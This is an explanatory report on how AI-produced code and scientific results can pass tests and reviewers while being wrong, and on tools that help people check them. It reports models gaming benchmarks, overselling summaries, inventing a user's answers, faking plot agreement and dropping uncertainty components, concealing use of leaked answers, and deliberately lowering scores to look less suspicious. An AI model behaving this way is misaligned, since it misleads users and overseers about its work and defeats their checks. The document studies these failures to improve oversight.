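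Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they say that this kind of failure is not deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare. "Unfinished work" would be a fairer name for most of it. Either way, a casual reviewer sees a program that passes its tests and handles each feature correctly in a demonstration. A realistic job that uses several features at once would expose the fault.

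Wrong code can pass a large test suite even when a human supervises the work. Claude Opus 4.6 built a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The established suite contained only valid programs. A person trying out the compiler would probably miss the problem too, unless they deliberately wrote invalid programs.

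The largest gaps were on large projects, reaching 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines, compared with at most 21 points on tasks of under 10,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Weak tests are also common in SWE-bench Verified, an established benchmark. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests of 49 of its tasks and found one for 28.5% of them. With so few tasks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 42%, even if the sample is representative. Across 134 sets of published model results, pass rates averaged 14 percentage points higher on the tasks with weak tests than on others that people had rated equally difficult. Wrong fixes that passed could explain the difference,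 but those tasks might also be easier in ways the ratings missed.

Tests also don't cover much of what makes code usable. METR (2025) found that agents' functionally correct code often needed changes before it could go into real projects.

### Summaries that claim more than the code does

A misleading summary doesn't change an automatic grader's score, but it can persuade the person who checks the result. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) measured how often coding agents give misleading summaries in ordinary work. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, compared what the agents told their users with what the transcripts showed. It counted a session as overselling if a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete, or better checked, than the evidence supported. A session counted even if the agent wasn't lying, and even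 if it later corrected the claim.

The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, and in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. Severe cases, which were flagrant or had serious consequences, made up 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the Transluce sessions.

Many of the milder cases are easy to miss. One agent added a link to a website's sidebar and listed it under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. In a severe case, the tool for asking the user questions broke and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved them as the user's decisions. The user noticed only because they could not remember being asked anything.

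Someone who cannot program can still check many such claims against the transcript. If all tests pass according to the summary, the transcript should contain a command that ran them and output with no failures. Transluce's judge treated a claim of passing tests as unsupported if no test run appeared in the transcript. Omissions are harder to find because the reviewer has to read the whole transcript to confirm that something never happened.

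The rate of severe cases is more reliable than the overall rate, because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, challenged each severe finding and Transluce's researchers reviewed the disagreements. The milder cases had no second check, so the 34.7% may include more false alarms. The judge could also have missed omissions. Neither collection's rate should be treated as typical, because the two rates differ sixfold and come from different users, projects and models. Task difficulty may also matter. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws on experience that often involved very difficult or hard-to-check tasks, and says this probably makes such problems both more common and more visible.

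### Do stronger models game more?

Studies conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. In ImpossibleBench, they generally did, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, sealing access lowered scores by 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 points for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 points for Opus 4.8, all at maximum effort, but GPT models did not show the same increase. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps. MIRI reviewed these and other results and called them mixed.

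Part of the conflict could come from how the studies define and provoke gaming. Suppose a model games a task only after failing to do it honestly. Let *a* be the share of tasks it can do honestly, *t* the chance that it tries to game one of the others, and *s* the chance that the attempt works. Then

share of tasks passed by gaming = (1 − *a*) × *t* × *s*.

A stronger model has a higher *a*, which reduces gaming, and probably a higher *s*, which increases it. In this made-up example, both models are equally willing to try:

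| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Can do honestly (*a*) | 40% | 90% |
| Tries to game the rest (*t*) | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds when it tries (*s*) | 20% | 80% |
| Gamed passes on ordinary tasks | 6% | 4% |
| Gamed passes on impossible tasks | 10% | 40% |

ImpossibleBench sets *a* to zero because no honest solution can pass. It counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. SpecBench's tasks can all be done honestly, and its gap includes unfinished work as well as deliberate tricks. A stronger model is better at making the parts of a program work together, so its gap should shrink even if it tries to cheat just as often.

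In Cursor's results, Opus 4.8 looked up many fixes that it could have worked out, which doesn't fit the assumption that models game only after failing. In such cases, a model's score depends on whether it searches and how well. Newer models may search more often and more effectively, but the smaller drops for GPT models suggest that capability is not the only factor. Each model's training, instructions and tools may also matter.

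A reviewer can better judge whether to trust a pass by the kind of task than by the model's general strength. A stronger model is less likely to leave a large program half-working, but it may be more likely to get a pass it did not earn if the answer is online or the tests are faulty.

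## How do approximate or invented results pass as real ones?

A reviewer can test a suspicious program by running it on new inputs, but many scientific results cannot be checked so quickly. The output is a number, a curve or a paper, and often nobody knows the exact answer in advance. Graders therefore accept anything close enough to a reference value, and reviewers check whether the result looks plausible. A model can pass both checks without doing the calculation properly.

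### Errors inside the tolerance

Suppose a task asks for two quantities whose true values are 100 and 99, and the grader accepts any answer within 1%. A careful calculation would take a day, so the model uses a rough method that is off by 0.5%. It submits 100.5 and 98.505, and both answers pass.

Suppose the user needs the difference between the two values. The true difference is 1, but the submitted values give 1.995, an error of 99.5%. If both errors go the other way, the model submits 99.5 and 99.495, and the difference is only 0.005.

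For two positive quantities *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger and each off by at most a fraction *e*,

largest relative error in the difference = *e* × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Here that is 0.005 × 199 / 1, or 99.5%. Errors at the full 1% tolerance could make the difference negative. To guarantee the difference to within 1%, the grader would have to check each quantity to within about 0.005%.

This is the worst case. If the rough method instead overestimates both quantities by 0.5%, the errors nearly cancel and the difference comes out as 1.005 rather than 1. Someone who knows the method may know whether its errors tend to cancel, but nobody can tell from two passing scores.

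Small differences between large numbers are common in science. Chemists, for example, often calculate the energy of a reaction as the difference between much larger total energies.

Whether the rough method counts as gaming depends on why the task allowed a 1% error, and the submitted numbers are the same either way. The method is efficient if the task asked for an estimate within 1%, but it skips required work if the task asked for the full calculation and the designers allowed 1% only for rounding.

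### A physics paper that looked finished

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a research calculation in December 2025, and Anthropic published his account in March 2026. He gave the model only text prompts, and never edited its files or pasted in his own calculations. He picked a problem that suited a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself.

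Physicists use a number called the C-parameter to describe the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. Theory predicts how often each value should occur. The curve of these predictions has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the standard approximations give nonsensical results. Claude had to derive a better prediction, compare it with simulations and write the paper.

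Within three days it had produced a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots in which theory and simulation agreed. Then Schwartz read the draft closely and found that much of the agreement was faked:

- Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match, instead of finding the errors that made them disagree.
- He had asked for an uncertainty band with three standard components. Claude decided that one of them was too large and left it out, then altered the curve because it wasn't smooth enough.
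- Documents that were supposed to verify the formulas contained coefficients that weren't in the paper.
- Claude had replaced a formula in the code with a simpler one that reproduced a known result automatically when one factor equalled 1, whether or not the physics was right.

The most serious problem looks more like an ordinary mistake. Claude copied a factorization formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The whole paper depended on this formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was wrong.

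The draft looked finished partly because a polished draft normally takes effort to produce. Schwartz says that he would have had to check a new graduate student's work just as thoroughly, but that no student would have given him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect.

The matching plots were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose a correct calculation matches the simulation 95% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. By Goldman's formula for endorsements, a match multiplies the odds that the calculation is correct by 9.5. But if the model tunes a wrong calculation until it matches, wrong calculations match about as often as correct ones, so a match barely changes the odds.

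When Schwartz asked Claude to recheck its work, it found errors at first, most of them minor. But it tended to stop after finding one, and after a couple more days it reported none, even though the plot was still faked and the central formula was still wrong. It also wrote "verified" about things it had not checked. When Schwartz pressed it hard on a point, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. He could therefore conclude little from a recheck that found no errors, or from Claude admitting to one.

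Schwartz found errors by checking each step against conditions that a correct result must meet. He made Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, and led it through the standard cross-checks in his field. One tests whether the prediction depends on an arbitrary scale that physicists introduce during the calculation, which it should not. Another tests whether the new formula agrees with simpler calculations in the cases where those are valid. Each check exposed bugs. Claude hadn't known which checks to run, but once told, it completed each in about five minutes.

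Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught some of one another's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but he found a few places where they had all missed the same terms.

After Schwartz told Claude which part of the factorization formula was wrong and that it had to derive a replacement from first principles, Claude derived one correctly. The finished paper, which contains a new factorization theorem, came out in January 2026 after two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz takes full responsibility for its content and estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI.

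The final plot, which he confirmed with many cross-checks, looks similar to the faked one, so anyone judging by appearance would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

This is one physicist's account of one project with a model that is now a year old, so it doesn't show how often models fake results. It does show how much work an expert may need to do to find the problems, even in a calculation he could have done himself. Few peer reviewers can put that much work into a paper, and at least one physics paper that passed peer review is now disputed.

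### Uncertainties that are too small or too large

Leaving out a component of the uncertainty, as Claude did, makes a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a prediction has three independent uncertainties of 8%, 4% and 3%. Scientists usually combine these by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives 9.4%. Without the largest component, the total is 5%. The band on the plot is then only slightly more than half as wide as it should be, and a reader can't tell from the plot that anything is missing.

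A model that has seen the answer may have a reason to make its estimate look less precise, because too much precision looks suspicious. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside four leading developers, cites such a case. According to URIBurner's automated summary of the report, an agent thinking about human review widened a confidence interval so that a cheated solution would "look plausible". The summary traces the case to an Anthropic system card, a document describing the developer's tests of a new model.

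The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* has a section on "Covering up access to the ground-truth answer". An earlier version of the model had to estimate a quantity, accidentally obtained the exact answer by a prohibited method, and did not flag this. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on what is probably the same card, adds that the model reasoned that its answer should not be "too accurate". Anthropic found cover-ups of rule violations in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, all by earlier versions of the model.

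Suppose the exact answer is 4,217. An honest estimate might be 3,900, with an interval from 3,200 to 4,600. A model that has seen the answer could disguise it by submitting 4,200, with an interval from 3,500 to 4,900. The grader scores this as an excellent estimate, and the reviewer takes the wide interval as a sign of caution. The reviewer can find out where the number came from only by reading the transcript.

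Many such answers together could reveal that the model is overstating its uncertainty. If errors follow a bell curve and the intervals are accurate 90% intervals, the true value should fall in the middle tenth of the interval only about 13% of the time. If a model's intervals are nearly always centred on the true value, it has more precise information than it reports.

A model can also hide cheating by lowering its score. The notes titled *Overview* describe what appears to be a separate case from the same card, in which the model used leaked answers to train unfairly accurate predictors, then submitted a worse one "so as to appear less suspicious". Poolside's team caught its model because the score had jumped implausibly. Looking for such jumps would not catch a model that holds its score down.

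### Reported numbers that differ from the code

A model can also run one calculation and describe another. An example comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post mainly about how much less Claude Fable 5.2 cheats when told it is being tested. peralice ran the model on an unfinished benchmark of cheating, where it cheated in about 10% of runs on average and hardly ever in most of the test environments. The next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%.

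Fable 5.2 claimed that its solutions used certain numbers, but the numbers in its code were slightly different, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did. The grader flagged these runs as cheating. When the author skimmed them, the model's descriptions made the flags look like grader errors, but closer inspection showed that the grader was right.

Suppose a summary reports that a simulation advances in steps of 0.001 seconds, but the code uses 0.01. Both values are ordinary, and the larger one requires only a tenth as many steps. A reviewer can spot the mismatch by comparing the two numbers, without knowing any physics. To tell whether it matters, the reviewer needs either domain expertise or a second run with the step size reported in the summary.

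The mistaken first impression was reasonable. If a model games 2% of its runs, and a check has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, only about 27% of its flags are real. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would usually be right but would miss every case of gaming. The reviewer can't rely on the model's summary to tell real flags from false ones, because the summary is part of what needs checking. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but checking the finding about misstated numbers only requires comparing the text with the code.

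### Gains that come from leaked data

A prediction program should be tested on data it has not learned from. If the test data overlap with the training data, the program can look up answers instead of predicting them. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three artificial tasks to see how often AI agents would use them. Each agent received training data and a public test set, and tried to improve its public score through repeated experiments. The researchers then scored the final program on held-out data without the shortcut.

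In one task, the rows of data come from "entities", which could be users or devices. Each row has 50 measurements and a target to predict:

target = pattern in the measurements + offset of the entity + noise.

Every entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test. A legitimate program learns the pattern, which also works for new entities. A program that takes the shortcut averages the entity's four known targets. This also captures the offset, but it is useless on the held-out data, where every entity is new.

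The pattern and the offset each account for about 40% of the variance in the targets, and noise for the other 20%. If the total variance is 1, the typical errors should be roughly these:

| Program | Error on the public test | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the pattern | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Looks up the entity | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The honest program can't predict the offset or the noise, so its error is about 0.77 on both tests. The lookup's error on the public test is only 0.5, which comes from the noise in the new row plus a little from the four rows it averages. For a new user, it can only predict the overall average. Anyone choosing by the public score would therefore pick the lookup, even though it has learned nothing about new users.

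The second task uses public test rows that are near-copies of training rows and have exactly the same targets. In the third, the labels to predict are coin flips, so no program can expect to beat 50% without cheating. But an agent can get a high public score by trying many programs and keeping the one that happens to score highest. In the smallest version, which has 20 public test rows, a random guesser has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, but the best of 100 independent guessers has an 88% chance.

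Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents. Two AI judges examined the runs and found the submitted program to be gamed in 57.1% of their decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. The rate also varied by task, from 82.5% on the entity task and 72.5% on the near-copies to only 16.3% on the coin flips.

Testing on held-out data revealed the false gains. On the first two tasks, the median error rose by 1.005 from the public to the held-out data in runs judged to be gamed, and by 0.012 in the others. On the coin flips, median accuracy fell by 25 percentage points in gamed runs and by 0.5 points in the others.

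These gaps don't independently prove that the judges were right, because the judges saw the held-out scores before deciding. In 25 mostly difficult cases with a clear human verdict, each judge agreed with the human in 19. The 57.1% also covers more than deliberate cheating, because the judges counted any submission that depended on the shortcut, even if ordinary optimisation had led the agent to it. Standard methods that compare similar rows would find the near-copies without anyone intending to cheat.

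However, unclear instructions explain little of the rate. In half the runs, the prompt told agents to reject gains that came from leakage, duplication or entity overlap, and to report them. This lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

The agents' own descriptions would have misled a casual reviewer. Among the 681 runs that both judges considered gamed, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful method in 43%, and questioned its validity in 17%. A summary reporting that averages for each entity sharply reduced the error sounds like a discovery to someone outside the field. Reading the final program would not always have helped either, because in all 41 coin-flip runs that both judges considered gamed, the evidence was only in the record of the agent's experiments.

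### What a paper leaves out

A scientific paper describes only the experiments its author chose to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied what gets lost when an AI system both runs the experiments and writes the paper. They tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task they invented so that no model could have seen it in training. The systems had to build a program that decides whether a row of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule.

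In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a program that applied the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. Three of 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%, and another reported 97%. The researchers found that the system had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset in five runs, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. They found no training on the test data, which they had expected such scores to reveal. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither case.

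Someone who knew about the flipped labels would recognise a score of 100% as impossible. Readers of an ordinary paper rarely know the highest possible score, so they would just see a very good result.

Papers can also omit how a system chose what to report. The AI Scientist v2 had to select four of 20 datasets to test its method. When the prompt listed the best previous score for each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it didn't. A reader who sees only the four chosen datasets cannot detect this preference.

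The internal scoring step that both systems use to pick the best of several finished experiments was more revealing. The researchers gave this step five candidates, then reversed their test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the reversal but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory picked it 1% of the time before and 10% afterwards.

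Choosing the best of many attempts by test score inflates the result, just as picking the luckiest of 100 guessers would. The program did produce the reported score, and rerunning it may reproduce that score exactly. But the score is misleading when presented as if it came from a single attempt, and a reader can't correct for this without knowing how many attempts there were.

To measure how much the missing records matter, Luo and colleagues asked an AI judge to look for four kinds of flaw. For each kind, the judge reviewed 200 research projects, half of which had the flaw.

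| What the judge could read | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the judge did about as well as chance. Adding records such as the code and logs helped most in finding test data that had leaked into training, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. The researchers had inserted some of the flaws by hand, including the leaks, and edited the code and logs to match. Flaws that arise naturally may leave less evidence, so the records could help less in practice.

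Even with the full records, the judge wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If a tenth of papers had a given flaw, about 77% of the judge's flags would be wrong. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper, but warn that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs.

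## How well do people judge AI work outside their own field, alone or with AI help?

Reviewers who doubt a result in an unfamiliar field can look things up. David Rein and colleagues tested how well this works with GPQA, their 2023 benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes per question. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after a correction for errors they identified in retrospect.

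Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest,

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4.

An accuracy of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and 65% to knowing 53%. By this rough measure, capable outsiders found the answer about one time in eight after half an hour of searching.

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest subset. Models have since outscored both specialists and people from other fields, so a reviewer from outside the field may now be checking work by a model that can answer far more questions about the subject than they can.

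GPQA measures how well people answer questions, though, not how well they check someone else's answers. A worked solution gives a reviewer more information than the question alone, but a wrong solution also gives the reviewer reasons to believe it.

### Wrong answers before and after training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how often people accept wrong AI work. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether this training teaches a model to be right or only to look right to a reviewer.

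The study used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer could read about a fifth of an average passage in that time.

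In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the code.

Reviewers judged outputs from the model before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more for correct judgments. The training used stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For the programming task, they first observed that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing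 the two easiest APPS tests for each problem.

Training made reviewers approve more outputs in all three set-ups, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely moved.

| Task and training signal | Reviewers' errors before | Reviewers' errors after | Wrong approval rate before | Wrong approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
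| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Reviewers sometimes reject correct work as well as approving incorrect work. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate of wrong approvals only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase in that rate can't be due to the model failing different questions.

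The students put at least as much effort into programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten still made more errors on these programs, although the statistical evidence is borderline with only ten people.

### How the programs passed the students' own tests

Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the tests a student wrote. The trained model had never seen those tests, but it had learned to pass simple tests, and students mostly wrote simple ones.

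In one comparison, the trained model passed 26.8% of the official APPS tests and the original model passed 58.3%, yet the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote. A program that passes 26.8% of a large set of tests would pass three drawn at random only about 2% of the time (0.268³). But the students chose tests with small numbers and short lists, which these programs handled correctly.

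The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled loops and conditions. Students often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, but the trained model made fewer of those. When students saw no obvious mistake and the code was hard to follow, they relied on their tests.

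### The bugs in the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found problems in this study's code while trying to build on it. They describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post in the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that published the original paper.

They first noticed that the trained models in their reruns gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. This appeared to happen because the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward model saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument it was scoring, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

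A model in that position can't learn to be right, so it can only learn to persuade. Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. Reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which had been the sign of gaming.

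They then went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but the original decline also depended on the older model or some other detail of the set-up.

Wen's team told the critics that it limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers can't read long documents either. The critics reply that the paper never mentions this limit, and that the limit undermines the paper's main claim that misleading behaviour emerges from ordinary training. I think they are right about the second point, because a developer who discovered that a reward model wasn't given the source text would fix the problem.

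Chandna and colleagues' critique is limited because they did not repeat the part with human reviewers, rerun the reading task with the other reward model or retrain the programming model. They found milder versions of the same faults in the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged the model to write dense code. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

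The bugs affected how Wen and colleagues made the two models, but the measurement of the reviewers is still valid. People judged the models' actual outputs and accepted many more wrong ones from the second model. However, we can no longer use the study to estimate how often standard training has this effect.

The programming result is also more reliable than the reading result because its reward came from running real tests, not from a model that lacked the source text. Wen and colleagues rewarded other models for full correctness, and those models' wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often. If those runs used the same shortened prompts, the shortening alone can't explain why the programs fooled people.

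Experienced programmers accepted 30% of a small model's wrong programs before the model was trained to win approval. They had ten minutes, could run the code and earned a bonus for being right. This may be the most useful figure for a reviewer of benchmark scores, though people who can't program would probably accept more wrong programs.

### Training models to write solutions that people can check

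If training can make wrong work harder to spot, it might also make correct work easier to confirm. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school-level maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer, included several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

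The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then learned to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The next verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions, so each round fixed some of the weaknesses that the previous one had exposed.

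In the theory behind the game, the prover's reward *r* depends on *v*, the verifier's score, and on *q*, which is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 otherwise. The reward must satisfy two conditions:

- *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for any two scores, so a solution that fits the role always beats one that doesn't.
- *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂, so among solutions that fit, the more convincing one earns more.

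The goal is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects incorrect solutions from any sneaky prover of the same kind (soundness). Real models only approximate this, and the reward that worked best relaxed the completeness condition.

After several rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged solutions from before training, and the model solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax and suggest that a model might avoid it by reasoning in whatever way works and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

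The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had a single small flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. This part of the evidence is weak. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the human test of sneaky solutions was a pilot with design flaws.

A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it is hard to apply to the work that reviewers most need help with.

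Later work has mostly pursued the same idea through debate between models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites two training studies from the same year. In one, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using such oversight methods in production.

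### Written critiques

A simpler form of help is a list of suspected flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, people who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. This is weak evidence about specialist work, because a summary is fairly easy to check against its source.

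OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the programs, taking about 50 minutes each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. For mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

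A critique can help a reader recognize a problem they would not have found themselves. In one example, a program had to block access to files outside a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that someone could get around the check with a similar folder name. Anyone can confirm this, because "/safedir2/secrets" also begins with "/safedir". But many bugs take more background knowledge to confirm, and McAleese and colleagues noticed that even their contractors sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

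Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They also removed some of CriticGPT's mistakes, so their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model's own, though still more than reviews by people alone. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also invents more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff but not eliminate it.

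They also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Even so, most of these answers did not involve code, which suggests that critiques can help beyond the task a critic was trained on.

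All the reviewers in the code experiment were programmers, and the programs were short. Someone outside the field would have more trouble deciding which comments to delete. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes giving such a reviewer a critique of the critique, on the theory that each critique is easier to judge than the thing it critiques. In its experiments, people evaluated work better this way than by judging it directly with similar effort.

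### Does the critic find the real flaw?

Most studies of AI help record only whether a reviewer reached the right verdict. But a reviewer can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason, and an approach that works by luck on one set of problems may fail on the next. The FindTheFlaws datasets let researchers check the reasons as well. They contain long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Experts marked where the wrong solutions fail or explained why.

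For the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested eight models on judging whether a solution was correct and identifying the error if it wasn't. The table shows the share of flawed items in which the best model and human experts each identified the error that the reference experts had described.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 80% | 34% |
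| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |
| Single sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Single sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The low figure for medicine compares individual clinicians with reference answers that several clinicians together had supplied. The surgery figure comes from a majority vote of three on only 39 flawed sentences. A Claude model classified whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and its results may have been biased towards some writing styles. All the tested models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

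The third row is the most worrying for a non-expert. When an argument reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, both models and programmers usually missed the fault. An AI critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaws. A reviewer who can't follow the science sees "this solution is flawed" and a fluent explanation whether or not the critic has found the real flaw.

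FindTheFlaws measures how well the assistants perform on their own, not how much they help people. A model that finds 80% of errors could still be little help to a reviewer who can't tell which of its reports are correct.

### Two models arguing before a non-expert

Debate is meant to solve that problem. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, which gives each a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

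Carro and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments. Short debates that gave people limited access to a story did not help them answer questions about it. Debate did beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a source text that the judge could not. In the single-adviser setup, called consultancy, researchers usually have the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many human errors with one adviser arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have quoted. When the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat asking an AI judge the question directly.

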